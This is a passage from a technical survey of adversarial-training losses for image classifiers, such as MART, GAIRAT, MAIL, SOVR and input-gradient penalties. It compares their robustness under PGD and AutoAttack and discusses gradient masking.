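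Some outside evidence suggests that the KL weight matters little. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) gives more weight to images on which an attack can fool the model in few steps. It reports that adding such weights to MART from epoch 75 improved the results overall, but that applying them to the KL term had little effect.

A more serious limitation is that all six ablations used PGD, so they can't show whether a component makes the network more robust or only harder to attack with PGD.

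### The claimed gains

With a ResNet-18, MART kept 55.57% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 50.25% for TRADES and 47.55% for PGD-AT. Under PGD on a margin loss, the figures were 54.87%, 48.29% and 45.98%. The clean and PGD accuracies for TRADES are identical to those in the original TRADES paper at $\beta=4$, so Wang and colleagues may have copied them instead of retraining TRADES. On MNIST, where there was less room for improvement, MART scored 96.48% under PGD and TRADES scored 94.58%.

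MART's lead over TRADES was smaller with a WRN-34-10 and depended on the checkpoint. At the end of training, MART had 57.39% accuracy under 20-step PGD and TRADES had 53.16%, a lead of 4.2 points. When Wang and colleagues used the best checkpoint of each run, the figures were 58.56% and 56.40%, a lead of 2.2 points.

The MART paper also reports results for a WRN-28-10 trained with 500,000 additional unlabelled images, using labels from an ordinary network. MART scored 65.04% under PGD, compared with 63.10% for RST and 62.76% for UAT++, two earlier methods.

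Wang and colleagues tested whether gradient masking explained MART's gains and concluded that it did not. PGD succeeded more often than FGSM, and attacks with full access to the network succeeded more often than perturbations made on another network. The gradient-free SPSA attack did no better than PGD. Earlier cases showed that these checks can miss milder forms of gradient masking.

### AutoAttack on the released models

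Wang and colleagues released three CIFAR-10 networks, which allowed others to test them independently. The RobustBench leaderboard lists one of them, the WRN-28-10 trained with extra data. The table compares its AutoAttack results with the PGD results in the MART paper.

| Method | Clean, MART paper | 20-step PGD, MART paper | Clean, RobustBench | AutoAttack, RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 86.30% | 65.04% | 87.50% | 56.29% |
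| RST | 89.70% | 63.10% | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| UAT++ | 86.21% | 62.76% | 86.46% | 56.03% |

MART went from two points ahead of RST to three points behind. Its two clean accuracies differ by 1.2 points, so the released network may not be the one in the paper, and that may explain part of the 8.8-point drop.

The UAT++ loss also combines cross-entropy on perturbed images with a KL term, but it lacks MART's boost and weight. Under AutoAttack, MART was only 0.3 points more robust than UAT++, though its clean accuracy was a point higher. Different groups trained the two networks, so these differences are only a rough estimate of what the boost and weight add.

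Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, tested a MART network trained without extra data. Two of them, Xingjun Ma and James Bailey, had also worked on MART. The table shows their results for three wide residual networks at 8/255. The last column covers PGD-AT with early stopping, which ends training before robust accuracy on new images starts to fall.

| Attack | MART | TRADES | PGD-AT, early stopping |
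|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.62% | 84.92% | 85.52% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, 100 steps | 55.84% | 54.98% | 55.80% |
| PGD on a margin loss, 100 steps | 56.09% | 55.07% | 55.80% |
| Automatic step size and DLR loss, 100 steps | 52.90% | 53.66% | 54.67% |
| Margin loss, one wrong class at a time | 51.00% | 52.61% | 52.42% |
| AutoAttack | 50.94% | 52.54% | 52.34% |

MART was the most robust of the three under ordinary PGD, but it was the least robust under AutoAttack and had the lowest clean accuracy. The AutoAttack figure seems reliable, since Ma and colleagues lowered it only to 50.89% when they replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with their own.

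### Explanations for the gap

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) attributes the gap to moderate gradient masking, which makes MART look stronger under weak attacks such as 20-step PGD. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues instead attribute it to small logit margins, an explanation that also applies to the reweighted losses discussed next.

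Ma and colleagues studied a related problem they call imbalanced gradients. An attack on the margin is meant to raise the strongest wrong class's logit and lower the true class's logit. When these goals require opposite changes to a pixel, the larger gradient determines the direction of the change, which can lead the attack to a point where the network still classifies the input correctly. They address this by pursuing each goal separately before combining them.

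The paper judged six defences susceptible and left out MART, although MART's gradients were more imbalanced than those of two of the six. To count as susceptible, a defence's accuracy had to fall more than two points lower under the paper's attack than under the best existing single attack, and MART's fell 1.4 points lower. Compared with ordinary PGD, however, the paper's attack lowered MART's accuracy by 4.3 points, slightly more than the 4.1 for MMA, a margin-based method that was one of the six.

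The boosted cross-entropy may be partly responsible. Suppose a ten-class network gives the wrong classes a total probability of 0.5. The boost term is 0.69 if one class has all of it, but only 0.06 if all nine share it equally. Training therefore pushes the wrong classes towards similar probabilities, as label smoothing does, and this can mislead an attack on cross-entropy. The attack results fit this explanation. Switching to an ordinary margin loss did not help against MART, while targeting one wrong class at a time lowered its accuracy by about five points. That attack also used more steps in total, so the evidence isn't conclusive. An ablation of the boost under AutoAttack would be a better test.

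Ma and colleagues partly defended MART, pointing out that imbalance at the clean image can shrink during an attack and does not measure robustness. Under their attack, MART was 11 and 34 points more robust than the two susceptible defences with less imbalance. *A3T* (2022), which also treats misclassified images separately, reports that MART is 2 to 3 points more robust than its own method but generalises less well. MART's robustness is therefore mostly real, but the AutoAttack results do not support its claimed lead over TRADES.

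## Margin-based and reweighted losses: MMA, GAIRAT, MAIL and SOVR

MART sets its weights from the probability that the network gives the true class, while MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL are based on how close an image is to the decision boundary. An image near the boundary needs only a small perturbation to be misclassified, so it seems sensible to concentrate training there. MMA gives each image its own perturbation budget, and GAIRAT and MAIL give larger weights to images near the boundary. All three matched or beat PGD-AT under PGD, but they did worse than it in later tests with stronger attacks. SOVR, designed later to fix this problem, uses a different loss function for the hard images instead of a larger weight, and gained between half a point and three points under AutoAttack.

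### A separate budget for each image

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define an image's margin as the length of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it:

$$d_\theta(x,y)=\min\|\delta\|\quad\text{such that the prediction at }x+\delta\text{ is not }y$$

This is a distance between images, so we can call it the input margin to keep it apart from the logit margin. PGD-AT uses one epsilon for every image, although some images are much more ambiguous than others. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training instead tries to enlarge each input margin until it reaches a cap, $d_{\max}$:

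$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{\text{classified correctly}}\max\{0,\,d_{\max}-d_\theta(x,y)\}+\beta\sum_{\text{misclassified}}\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

The input margin is found by a search and changes with the weights, so its gradient is not obvious. Ding and colleagues prove that training can still increase the margin. If $\delta^*$ is the shortest successful perturbation, lowering the loss at $x+\delta^*$ with a suitable step moves the decision boundary away from the image. For example, suppose that under a one-dimensional perturbation of size $\delta$, the strongest wrong logit minus the true one equals $\delta-3$, so the prediction changes at $\delta=3$. If an update lowers this difference to $\delta-4$, the loss at the old boundary falls from 0 to −1 and the input margin grows from 3 to 4.

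In practice, MMA is adversarial training with perturbations of varying length. For each correctly classified image, it runs PGD with the length stored from the previous pass, searches along the resulting direction for the point where the prediction changes, and stores the distance to that point as the new length. It then trains on cross-entropy at that point if the new length is below $d_{\max}$.

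Two adjustments were necessary. The strongest wrong class can switch abruptly, which made the gradients unstable, so Ding and colleagues replaced the maximum over wrong classes with a smooth version:

$$\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{z_j}-z_y$$

This is zero exactly when the true class has probability one half. In the running example, the perturbed output (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) is on this soft boundary, although the prediction is still correct. MMA therefore tends to underestimate the input margin.

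They also had to add a loss on clean images, with one third of the weight. Without it, the loss surface around the images became so flat that $\delta^*$ was hard to find with PGD. This is worrying because the method relies on PGD for both training and testing.

### What PGD-AT does to the input margin

The same analysis gives a new reading of PGD-AT. For a network trained on the logit margin with a fixed epsilon, Ding and colleagues show that a successful update

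- increases the input margin itself if epsilon equals it
- increases a lower bound on the input margin if epsilon is smaller
- increases an upper bound on it if epsilon is larger.

The last case is the problematic one. For the earlier loss curve $\delta-3$ with epsilon equal to 5, the PGD-AT loss is 2. An update that changes the curve to $(\delta-2)/3$ lowers this loss to 1. It also raises the upper bound, which is the distance at which the loss reaches 2, from 5 to 8. But the prediction now changes at a distance of 2 instead of 3, so the image has become easier to attack.

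Increasing a lower bound on the input margin need not increase the margin itself, so the second case does not guarantee a larger margin after every update either. Still, by this argument, PGD-AT should do little to increase input margins that are well below epsilon. Ding and colleagues tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 training images, measuring perturbations by Euclidean length. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had an input margin below 0.05 with PGD-AT, compared with 20.4% with MMA.

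The argument also predicts that training will go poorly when epsilon is large from the start. With epsilon at 24/255 from the start, PGD-AT ended at about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. When epsilon grew gradually over the first 50 epochs, the same method reached 58.36% on clean images. These results fit the argument, but the unstable gradients that Dong and colleagues found in PGD-AT could also explain them.

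The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results. The attack combines PGD from ten random starts with perturbations generated against the other networks in the study.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, epsilon 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| PGD-AT, epsilon 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
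| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

MMA kept most of the robustness at large budgets without the heavy loss of clean accuracy, which is useful if the attacker's budget is unknown. But at the standard budget, it was nearly six points behind the released TRADES network. Ding and colleagues checked for gradient masking with the gradient-free SPSA attack. It found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed, but they ran it on only 100 images per network.

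### GAIRAT: counting attack steps

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) keeps epsilon fixed and changes each image's weight in the loss. Its premise is that even large networks lack the capacity to fit adversarial examples. A ResNet-18 easily fits all the clean CIFAR-10 training images, but after 100 epochs of PGD-AT it still makes many errors on the perturbed ones. If capacity is scarce, the paper argues, training should use it on "attackable" images near the boundary rather than "guarded" ones far from it.

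Cross-entropy is already larger on images that the network gets wrong. But the GAIRAT paper argues that adversarial training teaches the network to avoid large losses, so the size of the loss becomes a poorer guide to which images matter.

GAIRAT estimates the distance to the boundary by counting. During a PGD attack of $K$ steps, $\kappa$ is the number of steps that begin with the image still correctly classified. The weight is

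$$w=\tfrac12\Big[1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big]$$

and GAIRAT then rescales the weights within each batch. With $K=10$ and $\lambda=0$, they are as follows.

| $\kappa$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

An image that the network misclassifies before the attack therefore gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that stays correctly classified until the last step. A larger $\lambda$ makes the weights more equal, and the method becomes PGD-AT as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. The weights apply only after the first 30 epochs, because the step count is not very informative while the network is still poorly trained.

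On a WRN-32-10, GAIRAT raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. With five restarts of 40 steps each, the gain shrank to 4.3 points. Both tests used PGD on cross-entropy, the same attack as in training.

### Scaling the logits

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues, March 2021) showed that a very small change to PGD eliminated this gain. The modified attack multiplied the logits by a positive constant before softmax, which cut the accuracy of GAIRAT trained only on CIFAR-10 from 55% to 44%. Against a PGD-AT network, PGD was already strongest with unscaled logits.

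Scaling the logits changes only the direction in which the attack searches, not the predictions. Each wrong class pulls the attack towards itself in proportion to its probability. Small logits make these probabilities nearly equal, which is also what made label-smoothed networks hard to attack. Scaling the logits up makes the probabilities unequal again.

Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class a logit of 1, its strongest rival 0.8 and each of the other eight classes 0.5. The attacker should aim for the rival, but the eight weaker classes together get 86% of the weight in the attack's direction and the rival only 14%, so the attack mostly follows the average direction of the weaker classes. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives 10, 8 and 5 and raises the rival's share to 72%, which makes the attack behave much more like one on the logit margin.

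A constant that is too large would make the gradient vanish, which the DLR loss prevents. Cross-entropy therefore works best as an attack loss when the logits are neither very close together nor very far apart. PGD-AT happens to produce logits in a suitable range, while GAIRAT makes them too small.

GAIRAT's weakness also appears under other attacks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 five times with each of several losses. GAIRAT's accuracy averaged 54.81% under 100-step PGD, but 39.86% under the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which targets the margin, and 33.35% under AutoAttack. PGD-AT's accuracy fell only from 48.91% under PGD to 44.90% under AutoAttack.

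The GAIRAT paper concedes in its conclusion that the method "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks", but argues that nobody can expect training on one attack to protect against all others. This is a weak defence, because PGD-AT also trains on PGD alone and lost only four points. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested the explanation more directly by using the CW attack in GAIRAT's training. Accuracy under CW dropped just as before, so the mismatch between training and test attacks cannot be the main cause.

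### MAIL: a margin between probabilities

Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's weakness to the step count. It takes only a few values, and the largest is ambiguous. With ten steps, $\kappa=10$ covers both images on which no attack can fool the network and images on which the attack would have succeeded at the next step. The count also depends on the attack's path. In one of their examples, ordinary PGD made almost no progress after step 14 and had still not fooled the network after 50 steps, so the image looked very safe. A version of PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size succeeded at around the fifteenth step.

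Their method, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), uses the network's output on the perturbed image instead:

$$\mathrm{PM}=q_y-\max_{j\ne y}q_j,\qquad w=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)\big)$$

PM is the probabilistic margin, $q$ is the output on the perturbed image, $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weights change with the margin, and $\beta$ sets the margin around which they change. The MAIL experiments with PGD-AT used $\gamma=10$ and $\beta=-0.5$.

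For the perturbed output (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), with the first class correct, PM is 0.1 and the weight is sigmoid(−6), or 0.0025. For the misclassified image from the MART section, with a perturbed output of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), PM is −0.7 and the weight is sigmoid(2), or 0.88, about 350 times as large. An image exactly on the boundary has a PM of 0 and a weight of only 0.007, so these settings favour images well on the wrong side of the boundary more than those closest to it.

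The weights vary much less when MAIL is combined with TRADES, where $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=0$. The same two images then have weights of 0.45 and 0.80, and no image can have more than about seven times the weight of another. The weights apply only to the KL term, so the clean cross-entropy stays unweighted for every image.

| Loss (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
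|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.86% | 48.91% | 51.61% | 44.90% |
| MAIL with PGD-AT | 84.52% | 55.25% | 48.88% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 52.30% | 48.10% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 52.89% | 50.60% |

Adding MAIL to PGD-AT raised accuracy under PGD by more than six points but lowered it under AutoAttack by 0.7. MAIL avoided GAIRAT's collapse in these runs but did not make the network more robust. Adding it to TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.2. On a WRN-32-10, the gain was only 0.5 points and the loss 2.4. Raising the penalty weight in TRADES also increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show that reweighting works better than raising that weight.

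### Entropy weighting and local reweighting

Kim, Tack and colleagues, in *Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training*, observed that reweighting makes the internal features of different classes overlap. More adversarial examples then have uncertain, high-entropy outputs, and a targeted attack can easily flip their labels. Their method, EWAT, weights each image by the entropy of the output on its perturbed copy. It adds this weight to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it:

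$$\big(1+\bar w\big)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big),\qquad \bar w=\frac{\text{entropy of this output}}{\text{average entropy in the batch}}$$

EWAT weights the two example images in the opposite order to MAIL. The uncertain output (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.94, while the confidently wrong output (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.64. In a batch of these two images, their total weights would be 2.19 and 1.81. Every image keeps a weight of at least 1, so EWAT cannot neglect easy images as GAIRAT does.

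Gao and colleagues found that GAIRAT gave about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2. They also found that many of the 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD were not among the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW. An image that is safe from one attack may therefore still need attention in training because it is vulnerable to another.

An alternative, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), perturbs each image with several attacks and divides the weight among the clean image and its perturbed copies. If the attacks barely affect an image, most of its weight goes to the clean copy, so the image still contributes to training. With a ResNet-18, LRAT reached 53.01% accuracy under PGD and 50.49% under CW, compared with 51.16% and 49.74% for PGD-AT. Under AutoAttack, LRAT and PGD-AT were nearly tied at 48.60% and 48.57%, while GAIRAT reached 32.57%.

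### What reweighting does to logit margins

Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for a common cause by plotting the logit margins of perturbed CIFAR-10 training images. With PGD-AT, the histogram has two peaks, one for easy images with large margins and one for hard images with margins near zero. MMA, MART, GAIRAT and MAIL instead produce a single, sharper peak near zero. These methods reduced the margins of the easy images without enlarging those of the hard ones.

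Small logit margins are not a problem in themselves, because shrinking all the logits moves no boundary. What matters is the margin relative to how fast the logits can change. If $L_k$ limits how fast logit $k$ changes as the pixels change, no perturbation within epsilon can alter a correct prediction as long as

$$z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k\;\ge\;\epsilon\,\big(\max_k L_k+L_y\big)$$

The true limits are too hard to compute for a deep network, so Kanai and colleagues used the size of each logit's gradient at the image instead. Most of the reweighted networks failed the condition on more images than PGD-AT did, and networks that failed it on many test images had low accuracy under AutoAttack. The gradient at one point can be much smaller than the true limit, so passing this version of the test does not guarantee that an individual image is robust. The comparison between training methods still supports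 the claim that the smaller margins reflect a real loss of robustness.

### SOVR: a different loss for hard images

Kanai and colleagues argue that weights are the wrong tool, and propose changing the loss itself for hard images. Their replacement is the one-versus-rest loss (OVR), which treats a problem with $K$ classes as $K$ separate yes-or-no questions:

$$\mathrm{OVR}(z,y)=\log(1+e^{-z_y})+\sum_{k\ne y}\log(1+e^{z_k})$$

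Cross-entropy is close to zero once the true logit is far above the others. OVR also pushes the true logit above zero and every other logit below zero. OVR is never smaller than cross-entropy. For the perturbed output (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), where the first class is the true one and the logits are the natural logarithms of the probabilities, OVR is 1.53 and cross-entropy is 0.69.

Kanai and colleagues used a simple model to compare how the two losses enlarge the logit margin. In this model, the logits of one image start at zero and move freely down the gradient of the loss, with weight $w$, for a time $t$.

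With OVR, the true logit grows at a rate of $w/(1+e^{z_y})$. Once the logit is large, this rate is roughly $we^{-z_y}$, so $z_y$ is approximately $\ln(wt)$. The wrong logits fall in the same way to about $-\ln(wt)$, so the margin is about $2\ln(wt)$.

With cross-entropy, the pressure depends only on the logit gap. Once the margin $m$ is large, it grows at a rate of about $wKe^{-m}$, so $m$ is about $\ln(Kwt)$. The ratio between the two margins therefore approaches 2 as training continues, regardless of the weights and the number of classes.

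The ratio of the OVR margin to the cross-entropy margin approaches 2 slowly. With ten classes and $w=1$, the margins at $t=1{,}000$ are about 13.8 for OVR and 9.2 for cross-entropy, a ratio of 1.5. In actual adversarial training, Kanai and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.87 at the last epoch on CIFAR-10 and ratios between 1.5 and 2 on other datasets.

The model also suggests why reweighting harms easy images more than it helps hard ones. Under cross-entropy, a weight of $w$ changes the eventual margin by only $\ln w$. Suppose the average weight is 1 and a fifth of the images share nearly all the weight equally. Each of these images has a weight of about 5, which adds 1.6 to its margin, while an easy image with a weight of 0.01 loses 4.6.

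However, a larger logit margin doesn't by itself make a network more robust, because the logits may also become more sensitive to perturbation as the margin grows. The simple model can't be used to check this, since it has no attacker and no pixels. The better evidence for the new loss is that networks trained with it had fewer images that failed the gradient condition than PGD-AT networks did, and were more accurate under AutoAttack.

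The full method, switching one-versus-rest (SOVR), sorts the perturbed images in each batch by logit margin. It applies the OVR loss, weighted by $\lambda$, to the $M$% with the smallest margins and ordinary cross-entropy to the rest. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, $M$ was 40 and $\lambda$ was 0.4. In the example above, the weighted OVR loss is 0.61, slightly less than the cross-entropy it replaces, so SOVR does not work by making hard images count more. Applying OVR to all images enlarged the training margins further but increased overfitting, and accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at $M=40$.

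In Kanai and colleagues' AutoAttack comparison on this network, MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL scored 8 to 11 points below PGD-AT, EWAT roughly matched it, and SOVR scored 1.4 points above it. SOVR also improved stronger training recipes. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for wide networks on CIFAR-10. TSOVR is TRADES with the SOVR loss in place of clean cross-entropy.

| Recipe | PGD-AT | SOVR | TRADES | TSOVR |
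|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial weight perturbation | 55.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% | 56.4% |
| With one million generated images | 59.3% | 60.9% | 60.1% | 60.9% |

These gains are small, but they are measured with AutoAttack and averaged over three runs, so they are more credible than the larger PGD gains of the earlier methods. SOVR also adds little computation, since it reuses the adversarial examples already generated in training and only has to sort each batch.

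### More recent margin losses

Some newer losses again use the input margin. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compares two of them. The simpler loss, by Elsayed and colleagues, penalises every image whose estimated margin falls below a threshold $\gamma$. It uses the same linear estimate of the margin as Shafahi and colleagues' work on label smoothing.

The other, dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), responds to a difficulty that MMA ignores. Moving the boundary away from one image can move it closer to another. DyART therefore gives priority to the smallest margins, with a loss for each correctly classified image of

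$$\tfrac1\alpha\,e^{-\alpha R}\quad\text{if }R<\gamma,\qquad 0\ \text{otherwise}$$

where $R$ is the input margin. It finds the nearest boundary point with FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, which takes much longer than the linear estimate. Its soft boundary resembles MMA's but has an adjustable sharpness, so it can follow the real one more closely.

DyART came close to the best results on RobustBench, but this may be partly due to training on ten million generated images and averaging the network's weights during training. Brooks and colleagues used neither in their own experiments, to isolate the effect of the loss.

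AI systems have also proposed losses of this kind. In *MLS-Bench*, an agent running GPT-5.4 designed a method whose attack maximises cross-entropy plus a term for the logit margin, and whose training weights are

$$0.35+0.65\,\max\big(1-p_y,\ \mathrm{sigmoid}(-\text{logit margin})\big)$$

According to the benchmark's commentary, GPT was the only model to account for the logit margin explicitly, but the margin may have no effect on this weight. If both quantities come from the same output, the sigmoid equals the rival's probability divided by the sum of the rival's and the true class's probabilities, which never exceeds $1-p_y$. The formula then reduces to MART's weight with a minimum of 0.35. That minimum is probably its most useful feature, since it keeps the ratio between any two weights below three.

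### Whether hard images deserve the emphasis

All these methods assume that training should focus more on difficult images. Other work, including *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023), continues in this direction. But *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that adversarial training can fit the hardest images only by memorising their labels, which makes the network less robust on new images.

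CIFAR-10 training images can be ranked by difficulty, measured by how often networks misclassify them during training. In a PGD-AT run, when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest images and to fall on the test images. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images hardly changed. Removing hard images from the later part of training raised test accuracy, and by more in adversarial than in ordinary training.

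The GAIRAT paper had attributed the same late decline to easy images crowding out the rest. Its evidence was that reweighting reduced overfitting under PGD, which is a poor measure for a network with GAIRAT's weakness. The removal experiment of Lee, Lee and colleagues is a more direct test, but its result is harder to reconcile with SOVR, which also puts more pressure on hard images and improved robustness under AutoAttack. The explanation may be that SOVR and the removal experiment select different images. SOVR picks the 40% of each batch with the smallest logit margins, and many of these may be learnable, while the experiment's 10,000 hardest images make up only 20% of the training set and probably include more atypical or mislabelled ones.

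Lee, Lee and colleagues found no practical way to decide how many images to remove. They instead propose difficulty-proportional label smoothing, which keeps every image but gives harder ones softer labels to make the network less likely to memorise them.

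## Penalties on input gradients, Jacobians and curvature

Most of the losses described so far require an attack at every training step, which makes training several times slower. Another group replaces the attack with a penalty on derivatives at or near the clean image. If the loss or the logits change slowly there, a small perturbation should do little harm. But derivatives only describe how the loss or logits behave very close to an image, and a perturbation budget of 8/255 may reach well beyond that region.

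### The expansion behind the penalties

Write $\ell(x)$ for the cross-entropy on an image with its true label, $g$ for its gradient with respect to the pixels, and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a small perturbation,

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

Under the l-infinity norm, the attacker can choose each pixel's change separately. The first-order term is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives

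$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}g^\top\delta=\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

If the budget $\epsilon$ limits the change to each input coordinate and is small enough, the worst perturbation is roughly the FGSM step $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the input $x$. PGD-AT therefore does roughly the same as minimising $\ell(x)+\epsilon\|g\|_1$, which needs no attack. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, the penalty becomes $\epsilon\|g\|_2$.

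Small slopes add up over many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If the average absolute slope of the loss with respect to these values is only 0.01, with colours on a 0–1 scale, an attack at 8/255 raises the loss by an estimated 0.96 to first order.

The second-order term measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes. Doubling the budget doubles the first-order term but quadruples the second-order one, so curvature matters more at larger budgets.

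### Where the estimate breaks down

Suppose a two-class network's logit margin along the most damaging direction is $3-0.1t-0.05t^2$, where $t$ is the change per pixel on the 0–255 scale. The cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, which is 0.049 at the clean image ($t=0$). The table compares its true value with the two estimates made from derivatives at $t=0$.

| Budget | True margin | True loss | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate |
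|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 2.85 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.056 |
| 4/255 | 1.80 | 0.153 | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| 8/255 | −1.00 | 1.313 | 0.087 | 0.253 |

The first-order estimate is within about 5% of the true loss at 1/255, but at 8/255 the true loss is 15 times the estimate. The prediction has changed there, but both estimates remain well below $\ln2$, the lowest possible loss for a wrong prediction.

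The logits in this example are curved, but the first-order estimate of the loss can also fail when they are linear. Cross-entropy is almost flat when the network is confident, so its gradient there is a poor predictor of the loss after the margin has shrunk. With a margin of $4-t$, the prediction changes at $t=4$. The estimate made at $t=0$ gives a loss of 0.16 at $t=8$, while the true loss is 4.02. A network can therefore lower a penalty on the loss gradient by becoming more confident, without moving its decision boundary.

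### The local form of the TRADES penalty

The KL term in TRADES has a similar expansion. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the logits, a matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual logits with respect to the pixels. A small perturbation changes the logits by approximately $u=J\delta$. For softmax outputs, the KL divergence from the clean output $p$ to the perturbed one is exactly

$$\ln\sum_k p_k e^{u_k}-\sum_k p_k u_k$$

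if $u$ is the true change in the logits. Expanding this for small $u$ cancels the linear terms and leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top J^\top F J\,\delta,\qquad F=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$$

$F$ is the Fisher information of the output with respect to the logits, and it measures how strongly the probabilities respond to changes in them. The whole expression is half the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its clean probability. In the running three-class example, the logits change by (−0.470, 0.981, 0.693), and the formula gives 0.154, while the true KL divergence is 0.194.

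If the clean output were (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the same logit changes would give only 0.017. High confidence therefore shrinks the local KL penalty too, even when the logits are sensitive to the input. TRADES is partly protected from this because its attack uses the actual divergence at the perturbed image.

Jamoussi and Kountouris (2026), in *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, show that every sufficiently smooth f-divergence, including KL in both directions and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, has this same quadratic expansion up to a constant factor. Replacing the divergence in TRADES with another of these therefore only rescales $\beta$ when the outputs change slightly, and can make a real difference only when they change more.

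### Input-gradient regularisation

Drucker and LeCun introduced input-gradient penalties in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new data, and called the method double backpropagation. One backward pass computes the gradient with respect to the input, and another differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the weights.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence, using the loss

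$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}\|_2^2$$

They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in different fonts. For each dataset they chose the $\lambda$ that gave the best accuracy on transferred FGSM examples while keeping at least 97% of the normal validation accuracy. Each batch took slightly more than twice as long as in ordinary training, while their one-step adversarial training took about three times as long.

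The penalised networks resisted perturbations made on other networks well, and usually better than the adversarially trained networks when large perturbations were allowed. They were more vulnerable to perturbations made on themselves. Those perturbations also fooled every other network in the study and looked more meaningful to people. In a pilot study, 11 participants judged 16.4% of the altered MNIST digits to look most like the attacker's target class, compared with 2.0% of those made on an ordinary network.

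Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty gives at least as much robustness as adversarial training. But their accuracy tests used only single-step attacks, and their adversarial training used FGSM rather than PGD. In the TRADES paper, Zhang and colleagues reported that a CIFAR-10 model trained with input-gradient regularisation had 0% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

That result is damaging for the network they tested, but it doesn't rule out all gradient penalties, because the outcome depends heavily on the penalty's weight and form. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, made several changes. Against l-infinity attacks they penalised the square of $\|g\|_1$, the norm that the Taylor expansion calls for. They also avoided double backpropagation by estimating the slope from two values of the loss. For the Euclidean version,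 with $d$ for the gradient direction scaled to length one, the estimate is

$$\|g\|_2^2\approx\left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

Training holds $d$ fixed, so the weight update needs only ordinary backward passes. On CIFAR-10, this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. For the l-infinity version, $d$ is the gradient's sign vector divided by the square root of the number of pixel values.

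Their theory explains why small gradients are not enough. Let $m(x)$ be the true class's output minus the largest other output, and let $\omega(\epsilon)$ be the largest error that a first-order estimate of this margin can make within the budget. No perturbation within the budget can change a correct prediction if

$$m(x)\ge\epsilon\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_1+\omega(\epsilon)$$

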